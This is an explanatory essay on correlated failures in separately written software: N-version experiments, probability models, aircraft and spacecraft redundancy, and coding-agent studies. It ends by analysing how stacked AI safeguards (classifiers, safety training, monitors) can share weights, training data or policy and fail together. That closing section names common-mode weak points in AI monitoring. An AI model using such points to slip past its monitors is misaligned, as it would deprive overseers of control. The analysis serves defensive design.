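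## Whether separately written programs fail independently

The BFS could rescue a crew only if it kept working on the inputs that made PASS fail. NASA's records cannot show how often that would have happened, and a single pair of programs would be a poor basis for an estimate. Researchers have instead collected many separately written versions of one program, run them on the same inputs and counted how often they fail together.

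Much of this work concerns N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version to the same specification, the versions run at the same time, and a voter takes the majority answer. The reliability calculations behind the method assumed that the versions fail independently.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Graduate and final-year students wrote 27 versions of the same program, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was a simplified part of a missile defence system. The program received radar echoes as points on a plane and checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted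 inside a circle of a given radius. It then decided whether to launch an interceptor.

The experimenters tried to remove other explanations for shared failures. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so they rewrote it. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email. They also supplied a routine for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each version got a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every version.

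Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. Each version produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and it failed on that input if any result differed from that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Every input represented an unusual radar event. If such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about 20 years of use.

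The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, or slightly less than 1 per cent. The average version failed on about 700, or 0.07 per cent.

But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
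| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincident failures would occur even if the versions failed independently. To work out how many, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate the probability that no version fails on an input and the probability that exactly one does, then subtracted both from one to get the probability that two or more fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that repeats the calculation, puts the expected number at 127, about a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson put the gap at 100.51 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

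Some versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 of the million inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on all 71 too. Version 12 failed on 427 inputs in total, so if it had failed independently of version 7, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.03.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and their preliminary analysis suggested that about half involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer also checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers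 forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

The students had named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. Knight and Leveson therefore suggested that some parts of a task lead different people into the same mistakes. They also suggested that testing and compilers may catch one-off slips more easily than shared misconceptions, so the faults that remain are the shared ones. If so, testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines these opposing effects mathematically.

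Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, not that it doesn't work.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

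Avižienis wrote that Knight and Leveson's results reflected a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were better than those from their critics' laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wherever UCLA had published failure rates. In one of Kelly's experiments there, the average version failed on 27 per cent of inputs, though his inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The UCLA experiments had also used students. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even the most experienced programmers wrote versions that shared failures with others. One programmer with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with none.

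Joseph thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not be enough for a system on which lives depended. But the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases were only an entry requirement. Knight and Leveson added that in a separate study by Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

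The critics also argued that the task was too small to leave much room for different solutions. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment with flight control software. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was longer largely because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less freedom to differ.

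Joseph objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voting system goes wrong only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer. If two versions fail in different ways, the voter can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no result has still failed. Which view is right depends on the application. A reactor protection system can shut the reactor down when its programs disagree, but the Shuttle could not stop in the middle of an ascent.

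Finally, the critics said that UCLA's flight control experiment had given a different result. Its six versions contained 82 faults before acceptance testing, and only one pair of these faults was identical. But two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found many such cases. Counting identical faults therefore does not test independence, and UCLA had not published the failure data needed to test it. A NASA-led group that included Kelly collected such data from 20 programs written at four universities, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

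Bishop raises a doubt that the critics missed. In the missile task, a condition counts as true if any suitable group of radar points satisfies it, so a mistake about one group can affect the output only when no other group satisfies the condition. That depends on the input, which is the same for every version, so unrelated mistakes tend to cause failures on the same inputs. Suppose two versions make internal errors independently, but errors can affect the output on only the same one input in ten. Theversions will then fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bishop calculates that this effect, called error masking, could raise coincident failures in the missile task by a factor of ten to a hundred, and he thinks the task may be close to a worst case.

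This is a good reason not to apply the tenfold excess to other programs. But it does not justify assuming that programs fail independently, because most contain some logic that can hide errors. The programs in the NASA-led experiment had little such logic, and they still failed together because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

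Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs. Their only assumption about the programmers is that they find some inputs harder to handle correctly than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x when a randomly chosen programmer writes it. If 5 per cent of all possible programmers would get x wrong, θ(x) is 0.05. Write E[ ] for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use. The probability that one version fails on a random input is then

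P(one fails) = E[θ].

Now take two versions whose programmers worked separately. For any particular input x, one programmer's mistake has no influence on the other's, so the probability that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so this is the same as

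P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in that case separately written versions fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that nobody ever fails on the rest.

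- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.
- Independence predicts that two versions fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000.
- They actually fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The prediction is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the second version still cuts the risk tenfold. This is because the first version fails only on hard inputs, where the second version fails one time in ten.

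The tenfold gain requires a system that can use whichever version is right, as the Shuttle's crew could if they recognised that PASS had failed. A majority vote among three versions gives only a 3.6-fold gain over a single version. On a hard input, at least two of the three fail with probability 0.028, so the vote fails on 2.8 inputs in 10,000.

Eckhardt and Lee point out that rare failures are not necessarily independent, because independence depends on how evenly difficulty is spread across inputs. In one of their examples, a version fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, voting among five versions would reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100,000, but with uneven difficulty the reduction is only about a hundredfold. Getting below one failure in a billion then takes 17 versions, instead of the 5 needed under independence.

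Adding versions can make a wrong result more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers would get an input wrong, the majority of three versions will be wrong on it about 65 per cent of the time, and larger votes will be wrong more often. A misleading specification can create such inputs. The specification for Flight 501 may have done so, since any team that followed it would have kept the alignment function running after lift-off.

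The model describes the average over all pairs of versions that programmers might write. A particular pair may do better, and two versions whose faults affect different inputs will never fail together. But a project that commissions two versions cannot know beforehand which kind of pair it will get.

### Making different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers working in the same way. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption. As van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, explains, their extended model gives each development method its own difficulty function. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, then

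P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, it is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, suppose that each method has trouble with 1 per cent of inputs, again with a failure probability of 0.1 on those and zero on the rest. The result depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

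| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | Never |

The third row matches independence, because B finds one input in a hundred hard and A's hard inputs are no exception.

Two programs can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which is called negative dependence. Bishop describes measurements on early versions of the reactor protection programs written in England, Norway and Finland. Researchers switched individual faults on and off, measured how often each pair of faults caused a joint failure, and compared that rate with the rate expected under independence. The results ranged from strong positive to strong negative dependence. In the most negative cases, one program's fault could only produce a 1 where the answer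 was 0, and the other's could only produce a 0 where the answer was 1, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once.

That was luck, however, and engineers need a way to bring it about on purpose. There is only weak evidence for the most obvious method, using different programming languages. Bishop found little connection between the choice of language and the number of shared faults. Van der Meulen studied programs submitted from around the world to an online programming contest, and found that pairing programs in C, C++ and Pascal added only a small gain. A language can prevent certain slips, but programmers still have to understand the same geometry. Different designs are more promising, such as the different ways PASS and the BFS scheduled their tasks.

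### Why testing cannot confirm independence

Butler and Finelli argue that, for the systems that most need such evidence, testing the versions together cannot establish whether they fail independently. These are life-critical systems, which were usually required to have a failure probability of about one in ten million to one in a billion for a flight of 1 to 10 hours.

They first show that almost all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming that the versions fail independently, rather than from the versions' measured quality. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, with one run per second and a majority vote. If the failures are independent, the probability that the vote fails during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the same failure rates allow any probability from zero to about 1 in 100.

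Only measuring how often the versions fail together can replace the assumption of independence with evidence, and this rate has to be as low as the target failure rate for the whole system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

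Shorter tests can be badly misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, any given pair would fail together once in 10 billion hours, but suppose joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have more than a 90 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers would probably conclude that the versions failed independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

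Experiments can therefore refute independence but cannot confirm it at these levels. Knight and Leveson could refute it because their versions failed often enough to produce 1,255 coincident failures. If their programs had been as reliable as an airliner's are meant to be, a million tests would probably have produced no failures. Butler and Finelli extend the argument to any model that allows for some dependence, because engineers would have to check it at the same failure rates, which are too low to measure by testing.

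The argument is sound, but it concerns what engineers can demonstrate, and a second version could still be useful. The argument also applies to a single program, because nobody can measure a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours for that either.

### How much a dependent version is worth

Knight and Leveson's own data show a substantial gain from voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that an average version failed 698 times in a million, while an average set of three, voting by majority, failed 37 times, or about 19 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the average set would have failed about once in a million.

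Van der Meulen ran a much broader test on programs written for contests. He had about 2.5 million submissions to some 1,500 problems and analysed more than 60 of the problems. He paired programs so that a failure went undetected only if both programs failed. Among reliable programs, adding the second reduced undetected failures by a factor of around 100 on average. Among unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. The programs were short and students probably wrote most of them, so the factor may not hold for flight software. But the sample is large enough to show that the gain Knight and Leveson found was not limited to the one problem they studied.

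In 1997 Les Hatton used gains of this kind to argue that three ordinary versions can be better value than one excellent version. He expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst versions from Knight and Leveson's set to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose to between 18-fold and 92-fold as they removed more versions.

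Data from the NASA-led experiment showed the opposite trend. Its researchers had tested the programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. The gain was 64-fold in a condition where the average version failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs, but only about twofold in the condition where the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Still, the opposite trends show that Hatton's rule does not always hold. A project that pays for three versions cannot know in advance how large the gain will be.

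Engineers can also use several versions to find faults before a system goes into service, by running them against each other and investigating every disagreement. Bishop reports that this method found as many faults as more laborious methods did: 31 of 33 when researchers repeated the European reactor project, and 18 of 27 in a test on the missile programs. It misses faults that make all the versions wrong in the same way, as the BFS team discovered when its program and PASS agreed on a wrong answer.

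### Programs written by AI models

Most projects did not buy a second version because of the cost. AI models can now write dozens of versions cheaply, and two studies from 2026 tested whether those versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision. They gave the original missile specification to 23 models, running in five agent products, and asked each model for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

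Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. The versions failed 387 times on average, about half the figure for the students' programs, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Comparing this with the larger, tenfold excess of 1986 is misleading, because the worst version failed so often that it raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the 17 Rust versions alone, there were 419 coincidences, compared with about 5 expected.

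Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which are almost in line, the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program that makes this mistake will report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

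Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake reflects difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the requirement has only one reasonable reading. It fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that certain inputs are hard and different programmers fail on them for the same reason.

Changing the language or the agent made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The figure was 87 out of 158 (55 per cent) for pairs from different agent products and 34 out of 52 (65 per cent) for pairs from the same product.

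Ron and colleagues then tested voting in every possible group of three from the 48 versions, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the average improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which more testing could have exposed. That version accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and the other 47 average only 173. Voting did little about the common mistake. The worst combination failed on 419 inputs, and so did those at the 95th percentile, which suggests that when two of the three versions had the circle wrong, the voted result was wrong too.

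*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more problems. It used 224 programming-contest tasks, excluding those that were too easy or too hard for earlier models. Twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of task, language and prompt style. There were five languages and three prompt styles: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

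For each remaining pair of faulty programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 4 out of 10 tests and another fails 5, they would share 2 failures on average by chance. About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary inputs, and 72 per cent did on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

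This baseline treats all tests as equally difficult, which Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Some of the excess must come from tests that are hard for every model. This makes no difference to a user, because unequal difficulty is what makes versions fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's mathematical model.

A single program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time on average. A vote among three raised this to 90 per cent and a vote among five to 91 per cent. To separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the programs, the researchers calculated what share of the gain expected from independent failures the vote achieved:

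| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly mattered. The gain also depended on which models were mixed. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. Some pairs of weak models gained very little, and one pair did worse with five programs than a single program would have.

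The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one task, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same fault: they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values in it were arranged. Programs that look different, or even fail on different tests, may therefore have the same fault.

The two studies disagree about how much it helps to change the source of the code. Ron and colleagues found heavy overlap across agent products, while Nogueira and colleagues found a clear benefit from mixing models. Nogueira and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they used 224 problems and several programs from each model. Ron and colleagues used one program from each combination and only one problem, in which a single mistake dominated the results. However, Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, and stronger models in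 their sample had more distinctive failures.

Adding a weaker model to a vote can also make the result worse, which the table does not show. The most reliable mixture, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97 per cent of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent. No mixture did better than the best single model. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure the strongest single model before they pay for several.

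## How much difference later aircraft and spacecraft use

In most experiments on separately written programs, researchers varied the programmer, the language or the AI model but kept the specification the same. Aircraft and spacecraft engineers can vary much more. Two flight computers may run different programs on the same processor, or the same program on different processors, and both may read the same sensors. Designers therefore decide separately at each level of a system whether to use identical or dissimilar units.

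### Seven levels of difference

| Level | How the units differ | Faults that may stay in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Separate authors work out what each unit must do. | A missing, ambiguous or wrong requirement |
| Algorithm | The units use different methods to reach a result. | A method that breaks down on certain inputs |
| Source code | Separate programmers write each program. | A coding mistake, such as a number that nobody resets |
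| Compiler | Different tools translate the source code into machine instructions. | A mistake in translation |
| Processor | Different types of chip run the programs. | A design fault in one type of chip |
| Sensor | The units read different instruments. | A wrong reading from one instrument |
| Physical principle | The units measure or move something by different physical means. | A condition that defeats one of those means, such as a loss of hydraulic pressure |

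A difference at one level does not protect against faults at another. If the source code contains a wrong formula, three correct compilers will produce three programs that all give the wrong answer.

Units can also differ only in the data they receive. Powell, Arlat and colleagues call this data diversity in *Tolerance of Design Faults* and describe it as cheaper than writing a second program. It works when only a rare combination of values triggers a fault, because a slightly different input may avoid that combination. Ariane 5's two SRIs had some data diversity because each had its own sensors, but this separated their shutdowns by only about 0.05 seconds.

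Separate requirements offer the widest protection but are hard to manage. Bishop warns that two specifications may not be equivalent, so the programs can disagree even when both are correct. He suggests putting the difference at a higher level instead, in a second protection system that works differently. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Either can stop the reactor, so nobody has to compare their outputs.

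Orion, NASA's crewed spacecraft for flights to the Moon, uses different physical principles to measure altitude. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, it normally uses satellite navigation to time the events of re-entry, and its barometric altimeters, which measure air pressure, provide a backup altitude for opening the parachutes. The Airbus A380 and A400M aircraft combine conventional hydraulic actuators with electro-hydrostatic ones, which have their own electric motor and pump. Airbus engineer Traverse (2003) counts dissimilarity among the advantages of the electric type but warns that it brings new ways to fail.

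### Airbus: two types of computer

Airbus has built fly-by-wire airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988. Their pilots steer through computers, as the Shuttle's crew did. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, explains that each flight control computer has two channels. The command channel moves a control surface, and the monitoring channel checks the command channel. If their results differ significantly, the computer cuts its own outputs and another computer takes over.

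The comparison between the Shuttle's PASS computers required an exact match. Bishop notes that Airbus checks only whether the results agree within a certain margin, so it can compare separately written programs.

The two channels of an Airbus flight control computer have basically the same hardware design but different software. Each aircraft also carries two types of computer, called primary and secondary on most models. On the A380, the two types also differ in their processors, code-generation tools and functional specifications. The secondary type has fewer functions and less demanding requirements for passenger comfort, and Traverse and colleagues consider it more robust because it is simpler. Powell and colleagues count four different programs for controlling the A320's pitch, on two types of computer from different manufacturers.

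Aviation rules did not clearly require any of this. Traverse and colleagues write that a manufacturer had to make a design tolerate its own faults only if it wanted to put less effort into assuring its development. Airbus kept the strict development process, judged that it already met the safety objectives, and added the second type of computer as "an additional protection". That explains why Airbus did not need to make everything different, but the paper gives no specific reason for using one hardware design in both channels.

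Keeping the two types of computer different has also become harder. Fewer companies now make electronic components, so two design teams that choose parts independently are increasingly likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams agree to use different components.

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which the second type of computer helped:

- On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose until both computers of one type stopped. A batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the full temperature range in its specification.
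- On an A340, an unusual failure of one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers, until a reset restored them.

They conclude that the dissimilarity is "fully justified". The two cases are good evidence for using different computers, but both began with hardware, so they provide little evidence about the value of different software.

In a later case, closer to the fault that separate software is meant to cover, an A330 lost all three primary computers as it touched down in June 2020. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp list it as an example of software common-mode failure. Running different programs in the command and monitoring channels did not keep the primary computers available, which is why the aircraft carries a second type of computer.

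Different programs may also accept the same bad data. Both channels of an Airbus flight computer receive the same inputs, so a second program helps against bad data only if it rejects data that the first accepts. Cousot (2009) reproduces a preliminary statement by Australian investigators about an Airbus that suddenly departed from normal flight on 7 October 2008. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its inertial units developed a fault and the autopilot disconnected.

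### Boeing 777: one program on three processors

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes. The lanes in each computer check one another, and two can declare the third failed (Bartley, *Boeing B-777*, 2001). The three computers then compare their commands for each actuator and use the middle value. Bartley, who worked at Boeing, calls the nine lanes "identical".

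They are identical only at some levels. Hill (1997), formerly Boeing's chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, says in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* that Boeing used common source code, written in the programming language Ada, for three different microprocessors. Palin adds in a newsgroup post that the software went through three different compilers. A design fault in one processor or compiler could therefore leave the other lanes working. A mistake in the Ada code would be in all nine lanes, and neither comparison would reveal it.

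Boeing had planned to have the source code written in three languages. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, includes generic errors, common-mode faults and dissimilarity among the matters the designers had to consider, so they did not overlook the risk. Accounts of why Boeing dropped the plan differ:

- Hill writes that Boeing found a single language to be the better choice "after extended study and much discussion". He gives no technical reason, but says that the timing of the decision increased Boeing's short-term costs.
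- The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reported that Boeing had to abandon "a conservative development strategy" as it hurried to meet its delivery deadline. The final version of the key flight control software arrived 11 months late.
- Ward (1996), in another newsgroup post, recalls a magazine article that said Boeing stopped the teams working in C and PL/M after 18 months and made them testers on the Ada program. The reason given was that experts needed to work together. Ward did not believe it.

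Hill accused the newspaper's reporter of bias against Boeing, but he was also defending software he had been responsible for. The accounts do not entirely conflict. Stopping two teams after 18 months would have wasted money already spent, which fits Hill's remark about costs, and moving their members to testing could have helped a late project. If Hill is right about the costs, Boeing was not simply trying to save money quickly, but pressure to deliver may still have influenced the decision.

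Giving up three languages probably mattered little in itself, because experiments have found that language choice has little effect on shared faults. The loss of separate teams was potentially more serious, since a second team might have avoided a coding mistake made by the first.

Boeing added more dissimilar equipment outside the primary computers. Four other units, mainly analogue, control the actuators. In "direct" mode, they stop processing commands from the primary computers, so the pilots can fly without the Ada program. The pilots can also move one pair of spoilers (wing panels that help to roll the aircraft) through a cable from the control wheel, and can adjust the horizontal stabiliser mechanically. The 777's fallback for a fault in its shared program is therefore simpler equipment rather than a second full program.

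Johnson and Holloway describe the best-documented software incident on a 777, an upset on 1 August 2005 during a flight from Australia to Malaysia. Software in the unit that supplied air and inertial data accepted readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty and passed them to the primary flight computers and the autopilot. The incident does not test Boeing's choice of one source program, because the mistake was in the sensor unit's software. Separately written programs in the flight computers would have helped only if one of them had detected that the data were wrong.

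### Orion: a small backup to bring the crew home

Orion's arrangement is closer to the Shuttle's. Four flight computer modules run the same primary software, and a different computer runs a separately written backup. Each module continually checks its own operations in duplicate. If it finds a mismatch, it stops sending commands, resets itself, gets the spacecraft's current state from the other modules and rejoins them. According to NASA, this happens within 22 seconds.

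Because a faulty module should go silent, Orion does not need its four modules to vote. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), a blog post that quotes an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the system uses the first working module on a priority list. But a design fault in the primary software can produce the same wrong result in both halves of the duplicate check, in which case the module would not go silent.

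The backup is there for faults that affect all four modules. According to the abstract of a NASA presentation, *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)*, engineers made it as different as possible, with its own hardware, operating system, compiler, software libraries and authors. Hirsh and Gupta's (2023) NASA slides of the same title, which list Ariane 5 as a precedent, describe it as even more dissimilar than the Shuttle's backup, which shared a computer model and a compiler with PASS.

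The backup does much less than the primary software. Hirsh and Gupta put it at about 20,000 lines of source code, although they also give just under 40,000 for the hand-written part. The primary software has more than 750,000 lines. The backup is less automated, so people have to issue more commands. Its main purpose is to keep the crew alive for about three hours while engineers restore the primary system, though NASA says it can also complete a re-entry or an engine burn by itself. NASA therefore did not need a second program that could perform the whole mission.

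NASA's general advice, in a 2023 bulletin, is also to use backups that are simple and dissimilar, "especially in requirements and test". NASA also warns there that restarting a computer often fails to fix errors in logic or data. If Orion's primary software failed because of such an error, engineers might have to change the software or its data during those three hours.

The backup takes over faster than the Shuttle's, which waited for the crew to press a button. During launch, burns and re-entry, it constantly sends commands, which the spacecraft ignores while the primary computers are active. If they fail or stop sending commands, the backup takes control immediately. This protects against a computer crash like the one the Shuttle crew experienced in the simulator in 1981. It helps less if the primary software keeps sending plausible but wrong commands, because the primary computers would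 still appear to be active.

The primary and backup software share some equipment. According to NASA's description, all sensor data passes through the same eight power and data units, so a fault there could affect both. Engineers also have to keep the backup consistent with changes to the spacecraft and the primary software. Hirsh and Gupta warn that people can forget about the backup when they change or fix the primary software, and that documents may not match the real hardware.

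On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the backup was active only during the last few hours. It issued commands but never had control, because all four primary computers worked. NASA's description, updated in September 2026 after the crewed Artemis II flight, mentions no takeover on that mission either. These flights show that the backup could run beside the primary software without taking over wrongly, but they did not test whether it could save the spacecraft if the primary software failed.

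### Why flight records cannot rank the three designs

| Level | Airbus: primary and secondary computers | Boeing 777: lanes of the primary computers | Orion: primary and backup software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Different, and simpler for the secondary | Same | Reduced for the backup |
| Source code | Different | Same | Different |
| Compiler or code generator | Different | Different | Different |
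| Processor | Different | Different | Different |
| Sensor data | Largely shared | Largely shared | Largely shared |

All three designs use different processors, but only Airbus and Orion have a second digital flight control program. Cost may be part of the reason. Powell and colleagues cite a study of one real system in which making the software tolerate design faults raised the cost of the work from functional specification to system test by 42 to 71 per cent.

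Accident records cannot show whether this money is well spent. An airliner's chance of a catastrophic failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the time Traverse and colleagues wrote, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours. Even if the flight control system had never failed catastrophically in that time, the record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 13 million hours. That limit is about 75 times the maximum allowed.

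Comparing two designs is even harder. Suppose one fails catastrophically once in a billion hours and another once in 10 billion. Over 40 million hours, the first would have about a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure and the second about 0.4 per cent. Most likely neither would fail, so their records would look the same despite a tenfold difference in failure rate.

Less serious incidents are more common, but researchers have not collected enough of them to fill the gap. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, analysed 55 software incidents in aircraft and spacecraft from 1962 to 2023, fewer than one a year across the industry. Prokop also found very little literature on how flight software fails. Powell and colleagues say that field data are the most valuable evidence on tolerating design faults,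 but that few field studies exist because the events are so rare.

Even with a larger collection, the effect of separate source code would be hard to isolate. The 777 also differs from an Airbus in its actuator electronics, its mechanical controls and how its computers compare results, and any of these could explain a better or worse record.

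## What AI safeguards share and how often AI models err together

Flight computers fail too rarely for service records to show how often two designs would fail together. AI models make far more mistakes, so researchers can give two models the same questions and count the errors they share. Most published counts come from exam questions and simple factual claims rather than working safeguards. Applying these counts to safeguards also requires knowing what the safeguards have in common.

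### A typical stack of safeguards

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with a biological weapon. The request may meet four safeguards:

1. An input classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, reads the request and may block it.
2. If the request gets through, the assistant's safety training makes a refusal likely. Developers reward refusals and other good behaviour during training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.
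3. An output classifier reads the answer and may stop it before the user sees it.
4. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads a record of the exchange and reports anything suspicious.

Some monitors run while the assistant is acting and can interrupt it. Offline monitors read the record afterwards, so they can only alert people. Developers also use language models as judges to score another model's answers during training or testing.

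Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines several of these. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, classifiers check the inputs to its generally released models, and the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced models as agents.

### What the layers can share

| What the layers share | Example | How they could fail together |
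|---|---|---|
| Serving code | The same software sends each request to the model and its classifiers. | A routing mistake lets requests skip every classifier. |
| Weights | A model monitors another copy of itself. | Both copies misjudge the same text. |
| Base model | A developer turns one partly trained model into both an assistant and a monitor. | A gap left by the early training remains in both. |
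| Training data | Two models learn from the same web pages or labelled examples. | Both learn the same false claim or wrong label. |
| Teacher model | One model writes training examples for two others. | Both copy the teacher's mistakes. |
| Written policy | Engineers build every layer from one list of forbidden content. | Every layer allows something that the list omits. |
| Test set | Developers check every layer on the same examples. | The tests miss the same weakness in each layer. |

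A model's lineage consists of its base model, training data and teachers. The written policy works much like a specification in flight software. A shared test set can hide a fault, though it does not create one, as happened when the Shuttle's backup team borrowed test data from the primary system.

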